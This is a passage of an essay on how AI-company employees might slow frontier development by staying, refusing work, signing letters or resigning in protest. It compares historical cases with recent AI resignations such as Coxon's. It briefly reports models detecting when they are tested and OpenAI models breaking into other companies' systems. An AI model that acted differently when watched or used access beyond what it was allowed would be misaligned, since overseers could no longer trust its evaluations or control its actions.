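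Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, gave several reasons why staff have lost influence. Layoffs have made people more cautious, and companies think AI may be able to replace engineers. Google also learned from 2018 and shut down many of the internal mailing lists that employees had used to organise. Some employees hadn't heard of the 2026 letter. By then, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, so refusing would have made Google an exception.

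When OpenAI made its own Pentagon deal, employees objected, at least one senior person left, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised, called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. He may have cared more about the customers than about the staff, but employees have more power when they can explain a problem to customers as well as to their managers.

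A company can easily withdraw a promise made in a blog post, so organisers would do better to ask for a more binding commitment. Google DeepMind's British staff tried this in May 2026, when they asked the company to recognise two unions. Fortune (2026) reports that they want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. It also reports that their campaign includes plans for research strikes, in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini. Google rejected the request but offered talks, which one of the unions welcomed, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

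A right to refuse work would help an engineer who fears that AI will cause human extinction as much as one who opposes drones. But a union bargains for what most of its members want. These members joined largely over military contracts, and they may not want to slow Gemini's development for other reasons.

### Signing a public letter

Engineers who privately want to slow down may each believe they are alone, and they can't always ask around safely. Signing an open letter takes a few minutes and can show them that others agree. In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter about the Pentagon's demands. They argued that the government was playing the companies off against each other, and that this could work only while employees didn't know where their counterparts stood (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the text).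 Both companies still signed deals with the Pentagon later.

Staff at more companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which came out on July 28, 2026. A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) found 1,324 a few days later, and the total eventually reached 1,386.

People signed for several reasons. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge here means that people agree, know that the others agree, and know that the others know this too. A researcher who raises the subject at work can now point to the list of signatories, and a company that wants to slow down knows that some of its rivals' senior staff might support a slowdown.

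The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, admires how the letter was drafted. The signatories asked for groundwork for a slowdown but not for a slowdown now, wrote "pacing" where earlier campaigners had said "pause", and avoided spelling out how bad the worst outcome could be. Those choices probably attracted hundreds of signatures. They also let a company support the letter without changing anything. OpenAI did support it, saying that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. A month later, it began training a much more powerful model.

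For many signatories, signing *Pacing the Frontier* was hardly dissent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the head of her company. But 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, signed anonymously, perhaps because they worried more about future employers than their current one.

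Signatories could also add a personal comment, which shows better than a signature what someone is prepared to say. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down a "deadly race" if they are to survive. When the list had 1,171 names, 76 signatories had left comments.

It is too early to credit the letter with much. Around the same time, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But OpenAI's models had just broken into other companies' systems, and Altman said this breach was the first he had felt "viscerally", so it probably influenced him more than the letter did. The letter would succeed if governments built the tools the signatories asked for, or if staff used it to get a specific commitment from their own company. It would fail if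 people signed and then felt they had done their part. Coxon, who signed in July, had resigned by September.

### Refusing the work openly

Conscientious refusal means openly declining a task on moral grounds without quitting. A researcher who refuses has to say which task she won't do, why, and what she is willing to do instead. She also needs savings, since the company may fire her and the law may not protect her.

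In early 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) includes one account in which Google's top technical executive listened to the engineers and postponed the feature, and another in which they got it reduced in scope.

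The feature wasn't very difficult to build, so Google could easily have given the work to other engineers. But colleagues admired the "Group of Nine", and current and former employees told Bloomberg that the refusal helped set off the larger protests against Maven. The nine had influence mainly because they were respected and refused as a group, rather than because they had rare skills.

In September 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation, a writer on an online forum urged worried employees at AI companies to refuse harmful work and let the company fire them instead of resigning. The writer said that if everything a company does is harmful, they should refuse all work until it stops its training runs.

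The argument is that firing a respected person for following her conscience would harm the employer. Journalists would write about it, and her colleagues would wonder what else the employer might do. So managers would negotiate, and other staff would learn that they could refuse too. Refusal is also a costly signal, meaning that people believe it because someone insincere would be unwilling to take the risks. A researcher who refuses risks her job every day and may deter future employers.

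The earlier arithmetic partly supports the proposal. The engineer's nominal share of the risk came to 16,000 expected deaths, but her resignation would avert only 6,400, because other people would do most of her work. If she stays and refuses to do the work, and the company keeps her on without hiring anyone extra, it loses her whole contribution.

The most common reply was that companies are rich enough to get around this. They could give her a harmless job with no influence, wait until she made an embarrassing mistake, and fire her for that. If they also hired somebody to do her old work, staying would have no advantage over resigning. This seems likely to happen to a lone engineer, but it would be harder to do to nine people on one team.

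Others replied that at OpenAI or Anthropic almost every task contributes to the harm. An engineer who declines to build one military feature makes a clear point, but if she declines everything, she is taking a very large salary to do nothing, and her employer can fairly give that as the reason for firing her. Refusal needs a definition of harmful work, which the proposal didn't include. "I won't help train a model larger than the last one until someone outside has reviewed the containment" would be enough, because it names a task and a condition and leaves plenty of other work she could accept.

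A harder objection to answer is that staying makes the company look more respectable. Every decent employee has this effect, even one who works only on harmless projects. The public also understands a resignation at once, while few outsiders can tell whether an employee is really refusing work or only telling her friends that she is. She can reduce the problem by making her refusal public, if her contract allows it. If she can't, and nothing inside the company has changed after a few months, her staying probably helps the company more than her refusal helps anyone else.

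Secretly obstructing the work is objectionable in a way that open refusal isn't, because it deceives colleagues and could leave a dangerous system with faults nobody knows about.

### Evidence from failing democracies

People who favour refusal over complaint sometimes cite research on civil resistance. "Pillars of support" in this research are the groups a government relies on, such as soldiers, businesses or religious bodies, whose members can withdraw or redirect their support. Pinckney and Trilling (2025), in *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding*, took a random sample of periods in which democracies were weakening and compared what resistance campaigns did with how people in four key pillars acted. Quiet diplomacy and relationship building did most to shift a pillar's loyalty. Once that loyalty had shifted, noncooperation was particularly successful.

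A campaign organiser who summarised the data for people worried about AI reported that noncooperation succeeded 67% of the time and verbal protest 33%. Quiet outreach moved a pillar towards democracy about 39% of the time, and campaigns that relied mainly on pressure did worse than no campaign.

Those percentages are less precise than they look. The study's data cover 293 tactics, and 57% of them were verbal or physical protest, so at most about 126 were noncooperation, and possibly far fewer. If noncooperation succeeded in, say, 20 of 30 cases, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. The uncertainty is greater if several of the acts took place in the same country, because they aren't independent tests.

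Timing may matter even more, because officials are most willing to disobey a government that already looks weak. Refusal could therefore coincide with success without causing much of it. Waging Nonviolence (2026) describes something similar at the end of the Soviet Union, when open defiance revealed how many people had been hiding their real opinions. It also notes that much of what researchers know about shifting loyalties comes from studying armies.

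Refusal is also likely to be less effective at an AI company than in a government. If the only official who can certify an election refuses to certify a rigged one, she creates a legal problem for the government. But if an engineer refuses to fix a training run, her manager can give the task to somebody else that afternoon, or to an AI agent. A government whose army won't fire on a crowd usually has no second army to send, whereas rival AI companies would carry on even if every engineer at one of them refused.

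The difference in risk between dissidents and AI researchers matters less than it seems to. Pinckney and Trilling studied democracies in decline, not dictatorships. When readers of the summary objected that dissidents risk violence while AI researchers risk only their jobs, the organiser replied that most of the people who defected had also been risking careers and friendships.

The study gives some support to refusing, mostly for employees whose agreement the company needs. At an AI company, the closest equivalent to the election official is the person who must sign the safety assessment before a release. For other employees, the finding about quiet outreach may be more useful, and talking to colleagues over lunch takes little effort.

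### How staying changes a person's judgement

All of these courses depend on the engineer still being able to tell, after two or three years, whether her work is wrong. Her opinion can change without her employer arguing her out of it, because she will spend most of her time with clever, kind people who think the work is fine, and it gets tiring to disagree with friends.

When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, he listed the influence of working there among the risks, since he thinks people absorb a lot from those around them. An Anthropic employee, asked about shares, said they hardly affected his decisions. He thought he was more biased by his social circle, his stable and prestigious job, his reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. When someone pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, he agreed that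 this was a risk.

Equity (shares in the company or options to buy them) creates a more measurable conflict of interest. Suppose an engineer holds shares worth $4 million, and delaying a release for more testing would cut the company's value by 10%. If her vote brings about the delay, she loses $400,000. When the staff who judge whether a model is safe hold equity, others have an obvious reason to doubt their verdict, even if they are honest.

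Some people at these companies plan to give the money away, but this doesn't remove the conflict, because a generous person may find it harder to give up charities' money than her own. One Anthropic employee explained that the company adds three dollars to every dollar of shares that its earlier employees donate, on up to half their equity. If the engineer pledges half of her $4 million, charities can expect $8 million. The same 10% fall would then cost them $800,000, on top of the $200,000 she would lose on the shares she kept.

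Refusing the shares would solve this, but equity makes up a large part of pay. Safety staff who turned it down would earn much less than their colleagues in capabilities, and some good researchers would choose capabilities instead. The company could avoid that by paying safety evaluators the same amount in cash. This looks like the best of the proposals, and staff could organise for it. Although outsiders see only the conflict of interest, shares can make a warning more persuasive inside the company, because someone who says "this will cost me as much as it costs you" is hard to accuse of not caring about the business.

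Carlsmith decided to accept his equity for now and keep thinking about it. He admitted that he wanted the money partly for ordinary reasons, such as security and perhaps having children. As smaller precautions, he planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value, and to stay in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic. He also agreed with the company beforehand that he would need its approval only for writing about his own work there, and that he could otherwise write freely about AI as long as he spoke only for himself. He had published his views on the danger before he joined, so anyone can compare them with what he says later.

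Most engineers have no published essays to compare their current views with. Before starting the job, or today if they have already started, they could write a page saying how likely they think catastrophe is, what they expect to change from inside, and by when. They should give a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI and ask for an honest opinion in a year. The friend may be wrong about the technology but will notice if the reasons for staying have changed.

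## How a public resignation can have an effect, and its record outside AI

An engineer who decides to leave can go quietly, or she can resign publicly and give her moral reasons. Rotblat's silent departure from Los Alamos could at most deprive the bomb project of one physicist. She can hope for more if she explains herself publicly, but people who hope for this are often vague about how a statement to the press would make a dangerous model less likely.

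A public resignation could have an effect by withdrawing the person's labour, making their concern more credible because they gave up a job over it, releasing information, or moving colleagues or officials to speak.

### What each effect requires

Withdrawing labour works only if the company struggles to replace the engineer and she doesn't take her skills to a rival. In the invented figures used earlier, the field loses 40% of what she produced, whether or not she says anything. Publicity adds to that loss only if it deters potential applicants. Signs of success would be an unfilled post, a late project, or higher pay for new hires.

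Most outsiders can't judge a pretraining engineer's warning on its technical merits, but what she gave up to make it can persuade them. They have to be able to see the sacrifice, and there should be no other explanation for her leaving, such as a quarrel with her manager. The resignation has worked as a warning if people who heard about it came to think the danger more likely. Press coverage doesn't measure this, since it only shows that journalists were interested in the story.

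To release information, a researcher must know something that outsiders don't, be free to tell them, and reach someone who can check it and act on it. Outsiders already know that the company is racing, but they may not know that it skipped a particular test before a particular release. Disclosing specific evidence like this is whistleblowing, and she could do it without resigning. Signs that the disclosure had an effect would include an official inquiry or a claim that the company had to withdraw.

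Colleagues may follow her if they already have doubts and are waiting for somebody else to go first. In 1992 George Kenney publicly resigned from the US State Department over American policy in the Bosnian war. Three diplomats, Marshall Harris, Jon Western and Stephen Walker, later did the same, as The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017) recounts. Kenney's resignation may have prompted theirs, but all four were watching the same war, and the other three might have resigned anyway. Stronger evidence would be later resigners naming an earlier one as their reason, or several people leaving when nothing else had changed.

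### What giving up money adds to a warning

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's next model is seriously dangerous. The odds are then 1 to 9. She knows one of the company's engineers and sees what he does. She should update like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance he would do this if the model is dangerous ÷ chance he would do it if the model is safe)

All the chances below are invented:

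| What the engineer does | Chance if dangerous | Chance if safe | Ratio | Senator's new estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives a warning and keeps his job | 40% | 20% | 2 | 18% |
| Gives a warning and resigns, losing $2 million in shares | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 53% |
| Does the same, but is so rich that he barely notices the loss | 10% | 5% | 2 | 18% |

The senator finds the resignation persuasive because engineers seldom give up $2 million over a model they think is safe. The sum matters only insofar as it makes engineers who think the model is safe less likely to resign than those who think it is dangerous, so the rich engineer's resignation gives her no more evidence than a warning from someone who stayed.

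Giving up money shows that the engineer means what he says, but he could still be wrong. If people like him would be as alarmed by a safe model as by a dangerous one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the senator should ignore the resignation, however much money the engineer gave up.

If she hears of him only because he resigned, she also has to consider the colleagues who stayed, because at a large company somebody will probably quit in alarm even if the model is safe. On the figures in the table, each colleague had a 95% chance of staying if the model is dangerous and a 99.5% chance if it is safe. One colleague who stays is only slight evidence that the model is safe, but about fifty would cancel out the resignation. This assumes that they all saw the same evidence and decided independently, which is unrealistic, since some people stay because they share the fear and hope to reduce the danger.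 A resigner's warning therefore regains much of its strength when colleagues who stay say publicly that they agree with it.

### What became of officials who protested

Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck's 1975 book *Resignation in Protest* is a survey of officials who resigned from the American and British governments in the twentieth century. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official made public criticism that was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable", at any time from six months before leaving to two years after. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, gives their main results:

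| | US, protested | US, left quietly | Britain, protested | Britain, left quietly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all resigners | 8.7% | 91.3% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 20% | 45.2% | 41.7% |
| Returned to government at all | 11.8% | 35.8% | Not given | Not given |

An American who resigned in protest was less than a sixth as likely to return to the same level as one who left quietly. In Britain, protesting seems not to have hurt a person's chances. British ministers keep their seats in Parliament when they resign, so they still have a platform and a political career. By the reasoning above, American protests should be more convincing, while British ones should be easier to follow up.

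Shapiro doubts that the figures show even this much. A protester may not have returned because the other party won the next election, or because he was tired of government. Shapiro also objects to treating people who resign quietly as if they kept silent to protect their careers. Thomas Jefferson left Washington's cabinet in 1793 without attacking the president, then led an opposition party to power and defeated the policies he disliked.

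The larger problem for anyone deciding whether to resign is that Weisband and Franck recorded what happened to resigners' careers, not whether policies changed. They thought a protest resignation was good for democracy even if the policy survived, because it improved public debate. They may be right, but someone who resigns to prevent a catastrophe needs the policy to change.

The most famous American case had some effect. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. Robert Bork, the next in line, fired Cox that night, so withholding their labour achieved almost nothing. But Shapiro credits the two men with helping to force Nixon to give up the White House tapes, accept a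 new special prosecutor, and face an impeachment inquiry. They had refused a single order that anyone could understand, and Congress had the power to respond.

Bork later told a congressional subcommittee that he too had thought of resigning. He doubted that any of the department's senior officials would stay if he left, and he feared chaos. His account is unusually good evidence that resignations can spread, because he stayed partly to prevent that.

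The same episode shows why people should check what a resigner tells them. Few knew that Richardson had spent the previous week helping the White House press Cox to accept limits on his access to evidence. When Anthony Eden resigned as British foreign secretary in 1938, the public also missed the most useful information. He condemned the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, but kept quiet about the incident that had made him leave, Chamberlain's rebuff of a secret diplomatic approach from President Roosevelt.

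### Parnas and the missile shield

David Parnas, by contrast, gave up fairly little and explained a great deal. Parnas (1988) recalls in *SDI* that the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) asked him in May 1985 to join a panel on the computing its programme would need. The SDIO was the Pentagon office in charge of President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, commonly known as Star Wars. Mohr (1985) reports in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that the panel's nine members were each paid $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned on June 28. The panel met for 17 days that summer, so he lost at most about $17,000 in fees, although he may also have lost later consulting work.

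His record probably made him more credible than the money did. He had consulted for the military for years and had never objected to defence research, so he was hard to dismiss as a pacifist. He told an interviewer that he thought the public was being misled and that he didn't want to take part in a fraud (Parnas (1987), in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*).

Parnas sent eight short essays with his resignation letter, and journals then published them. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins with how software differs from older kinds of engineering. In much of that older engineering, a small change in conditions produces a small change in behaviour, so engineers can test a design under some conditions and trust it under those in between. Software has no such guarantee, because one unusual combination of inputs can cause a program that has always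 worked to fail completely. Programs become dependable by being tested realistically and then repaired in use.

No one could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test the missile shield, and an enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of an attack. The war would also end before anyone could fix a fault. Parnas expected the software to be the largest ever attempted, and concluded that nobody could ever have confidence in it. Readers could assess this argument without trusting Parnas.

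In December Parnas repeated it to a congressional committee (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). The same month Congress told its Office of Technology Assessment to study the programme and analyse whether the software was feasible. The office made Parnas one of its 18 outside advisers.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) came out almost three years after he resigned. It reported a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically, losing at least 90% of its performance, the first time it was used in a real war. SDIO officials replied that the problems were manageable and that the military had deployed other systems without fully testing them.

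This is the best evidence here that a resignation can work by releasing information. An expert left and explained why, and an official body with access to secrets then examined his question and largely agreed with him. He may not have caused the inquiry, though. Even the programme's supporters thought the software was its hardest problem, so Congress might have asked about it anyway.

### Thousands of scientists refuse the money

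In 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative. By May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments (Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*). By the organisers' count that October, nearly 60% of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments had signed. One organiser, John Kogut, hoped to slow the programme's growth so that Congress would have time to reconsider it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'*.

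The pledge seems to have had little effect as a withdrawal of labour. In August 1985, when petitions were circulating at about a dozen universities, the SDIO already had close to 2,000 applications from academics. One of its officials said it didn't get excited about "two or three universities" that disliked its work (The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*). Most of the signatures came later, so these early applications don't fully test the pledge's effect. But another official told Physics Today that very little of the research was basic research, and companies and government laboratories could do the rest.

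The American Physical Society points out in *Interface with the Public* that the scientists could have refused the money silently, so much of the purpose of signing was to communicate. In the pledge, the signatories said they hoped to persuade the public and Congress. As a signal, signing carried more risk for some scientists than for others. An organiser quoted in *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* thought that refusing the money would probably hurt individual researchers, and a senior Pentagon official had told senators he wasn't keen to fund outspoken opponents. That was a real threat to an experimenter who needed a grant, but much less of one to the 25 Princeton mathematicians who signed, few of whom can have been planning to work on missile defence.

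The signatories represented their profession fairly well. A polling firm hired by critics of the programme interviewed 549 randomly chosen physicists. Of these, 54% called the programme a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed. But 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it, so the pledge went further than most physicists would have gone.

Public opinion changed less. In January 1985, 62% of Americans told pollsters for CBS News and the New York Times that such a system could work, and in November 58% did. Parnas resigned and the boycott began between the two polls, but chance alone could produce a drop of about four points.

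Scientists also objected without refusing the work. In June 1986 more than 1,600 people at government and industrial laboratories, many of them doing research for the programme, asked senators to slow its funding (The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star wars' under the gun*). They did not pledge to refuse the money, because for some of them that would have amounted to promising to resign.

### What the programme did next

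Congress doubled the Strategic Defense Initiative's budget in the first full fiscal year after Parnas resigned, from $1.4 billion in fiscal 1985 to $2.8 billion in 1986, and gave it $4.0 billion for 1990. These figures come from the Missile Defense Agency, which later took over the program.

The scientists may still have slowed that growth. Between fiscal 1985 and 1993, Congress gave the programme an average of 29% less than the administration requested, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor. But Congress had already cut the 1985 request by 22%, before either the resignation or the pledge, and it cut the 1987 request by 33%. If the scientists caused the whole increase of 11 percentage points, they kept about $500 million out of the 1987 budget. That assumption is generous, because Congress was also worried about cost and arms control.

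By 1993 the government had spent $30.4 billion on the programme, and nobody had built the shield Reagan described. The Soviet Union had dissolved, President Bush had redirected the programme towards defence against small attacks, and in May 1993 the defence secretary announced the "end of the Star Wars era". Parnas's argument still looks right, but the end of the Cold War explains the change of plan better than any scientist's protest does.

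### Whistleblowers

Researchers have measured the effects of whistleblowing better than those of resignation. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about one in six, more than the financial regulator did, so insiders do reveal things that official watchdogs miss. Of the employees who were named, 82% said they had been fired, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

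*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyses more than a million reports that employees made through their companies' internal channels. Companies whose use of these channels was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years. Some of this may be because well-run companies both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. If the effect is real, it is modest, and it supports reporting problems inside the company at least as much as it supports leaving.

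Both studies mostly concern conduct that somebody could punish or sue over. An engineer who reveals that her company is legally training a dangerous model gives prosecutors no crime to charge. She needs a legislature to act, as Parnas did, or customers to leave.

### When the critics go

Hirschman worried that the people who leave are often the ones who complain best, and Parnas's old panel seems to be an example. In December 1985 the remaining members reported that the software could be built with technology that could exist in several years (Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985)). The SDIO could then quote an expert panel in its favour, without the dissent Parnas could have written if he had stayed.

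But he would probably have been outvoted eight to one, and his dissent would have gone to the SDIO. The panel also still had his arguments after he left. It thanked him in its report, called battle management the programme's "paramount" problem, and recommended a loosely coordinated system, partly so that engineers could judge the whole by testing small parts of it. He also got a seat on a second panel, which worked for Congress.

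The objection is much stronger where critics are close to a majority. Suppose twelve of the twenty people who advise a company on releases want a delay. If three of them resign and the company replaces them with compliant people, only nine still want a delay, and the company releases the model. A lone dissenter whom everyone ignores gives up far less influence by leaving.

Watergate suggests that people who resign in protest and people who stay can help each other. After Bork fired Cox, he kept Cox's team of prosecutors going and appointed the new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. The resignations created pressure for an independent investigation, but someone still in the department had to run it.

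### Timing, and the exits people remember

A person can resign from a given job only once, which is a reason to wait until resigning will have the most effect. Richardson didn't have to choose when to resign, because Nixon gave him an order he couldn't accept. A researcher who sees the danger grow in small steps may never get such an order, and could keep waiting until it is too late for her resignation to have an effect.

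The warning lasts longer than the resignation. Parnas was still giving evidence five months after he resigned and interviews in 1987, and the press introduced him as the scientist who had quit in protest. His warning lasted because his argument stayed relevant for as long as the programme did. Someone who resigns predicting disaster by a certain date will be harder to believe once that date passes without one, and the next person to resign may be too.

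People tend to judge resignation by the cases they remember. Writers on the subject usually mention Richardson and rarely mention the officials who protested, lost their careers and changed nothing. Weisband and Franck's survey partly corrects for this by including the forgotten protesters, but it tracks what happened to the people, not to the policies. Some effects are also hidden, because a minister who quietly drops a plan for fear of another resignation will seldom admit it. Estimating how often protest works would require comparing disputes in which an official resigned publicly with similar ones in which nobody did, and any success rate quoted without that comparison is a guess.

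## What public resignations from AI companies have achieved

Several researchers have left AI companies since 2023 and publicly given safety or ethics as their reason. There are too few cases for statistics, but their differences make them useful to compare. Some of these researchers gave general warnings, while others made complaints that outsiders could check. Some stood to lose a lot of money. Each resignation can be assessed by whether it drew attention, revealed new information, or changed the company's conduct, the law or the pace of development.

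### Hinton and the departures from OpenAI

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk. He had thought general AI was decades away but had changed his mind. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Hinton put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20%. People listened because of his scientific record. He was 75 and gave up little by leaving. He also said Google had behaved responsibly, which left the company nothing to correct. The press covered his resignation worldwide, but Google kept trying to catch up with ChatGPT.

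In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he and Ilya Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. Leike's post got 6.1 million views. Sutskever left the same month and hasn't publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. OpenAI broke up the team, which is the opposite of what Leike wanted. Within weeks he was working at Anthropic, so a leading safety researcher had moved from one frontier AI company to another.

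Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left that April. OpenAI was asking people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo wouldn't sign, although by his own account the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox in May, Altman said he was embarrassed. Within days OpenAI released most former staff from their promise not to criticise it. It also told former staff that it wouldn't take their shares, and Kokotajlo kept his.

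None of the other departures produced such a clear change in a company's conduct. Kokotajlo's refusal wasn't enough by itself, since Piper also needed documents and other sources, but his willingness to lose the money made the story hard to dismiss. The change also meant that the next person to speak would lose less money. That makes a warning weaker evidence of the speaker's sincerity, but the public gains more from hearing people who would otherwise have kept quiet.

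In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. Some may have left because others did. But they had all watched the board fire Altman in November 2023 and take him back five days later, and many may have decided independently to leave. Either way, the departures left OpenAI with fewer people inclined to object, which is the effect Hirschman feared exit would have.

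In 2025 California passed a frontier AI law that protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. Kokotajlo and other former OpenAI staff had campaigned for such protection, although legislators had other reasons to want it.

Steven Adler, a safety lead, left OpenAI late in 2024 after four years and announced his departure on January 27, 2025. He called the race to build AGI, meaning AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, "a very risky gamble", and wondered whether humanity would survive until he retired. He wrote that no company had a solution to alignment, and that a company that wanted to be careful would still feel pressure from others that cut corners.

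The strength of that pressure was clear the same day, when investors were alarmed by a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Altman responded that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. The former employee's warning led to no visible change in OpenAI's plans.

### Two resignations in one week

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned publicly within days of each other. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* covers both resignations.

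In a letter posted on X, Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from a "whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He was proud of his work at Anthropic and now hoped to study poetry. According to Lichtenberg, the letter drew about a million views and 5,000 reposts in its first 48 hours. It may have been an honest account of why he left, but it didn't specify what Anthropic had done wrong, if anything, or what the company ought to do next, so journalists had no claim to check and legislators had no practice to ban.

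Hitzig wrote an essay in the New York Times about OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she argued that advertising based on what they say could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands or can prevent. She also thought OpenAI might already be eroding its principles to keep people using the product.

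In response to Hitzig's essay, a regulator can ask OpenAI which conversations its advertising system uses, and a customer can move to a chatbot without advertisements. But Anthropic had raised the subject just before her by mocking the advertisements in a Super Bowl commercial, and Altman had replied that they would pay for free access. He had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, so OpenAI had already changed its position once, in favor of making money. Hitzig's essay gave critics a better argument, but there is no sign that it changed OpenAI's plan.

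### Coxon's seven posts

Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old pretraining researcher who had never worked on a safety team. He spent a total of three years at OpenAI and then, more briefly, Anthropic.

News reports disagree about the day Coxon announced his resignation. Nolan says Monday, while Stanciuc and Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, say Tuesday. Tuesday is right, because X encodes the time of each post in its ID number, and Coxon's first post dates from 5:04 p.m. in California on Tuesday, September 8, 2026, when it was already Wednesday in Europe.

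In seven posts, he said that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understood the stakes, he said, but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. He said that executives choose sensible words for the press but express fear in private, and that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He didn't think a private company should start the final stage of AI development. He wrote that slowing down might take sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Stanciuc reports that he was leaving the industry, so no rival gained his skills the way Anthropic had gained Leike's.

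Coxon didn't accuse either company of faking its safety work. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. That is only one person's impression, but people who overestimate how reckless their rivals are will be too easily convinced by the defence that someone worse would build frontier AI if they didn't.

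He said the race, combined with models that are getting harder to monitor, finally made him leave. Models can now detect when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work. AI companies had already published results like this, so specialists learned little from his statement.

### What he gave up

Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Coxon told Axios that he had been there four months and so left two months too early to receive any. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, also gives four months, but it cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it closer to two, and mentions critics who put it at six weeks. On any of these figures, he could have received shares by staying longer. According to Nolan, Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that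 might approach $2 trillion, so the shares could have been worth a lot.

This makes his sacrifice easier to see than most. Axios points out that earlier resigners, particularly from Google, had worked for years and presumably received their shares before leaving. Coxon did keep his shares in OpenAI. But he accused OpenAI too, and the ban he suggested would presumably make those shares worth less, so he was still arguing against his own financial interest.

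Even Coxon's critics mostly grant that he is sincere. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raises the better objection in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon already feared AI, and belonged to an organised movement that shares the fear, before either company hired him. Goertzel had accepted the story of a programmer suddenly alarmed by his own work until Goertzel's son looked into it.

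If Goertzel is right, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence about what he saw inside the company. In the earlier example, an engineer's resignation multiplied the odds of danger by ten. An engineer who arrived already convinced might resign 20% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% if it were safe (these numbers are invented too). His resignation would only double the odds, no more than a warning from someone who kept his job. Coxon could still be right, and having worried for years may be why he noticed what others ignored. But people who heard him say "I worked there and I'm frightened" may have assumed that his fear came from working there.

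### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

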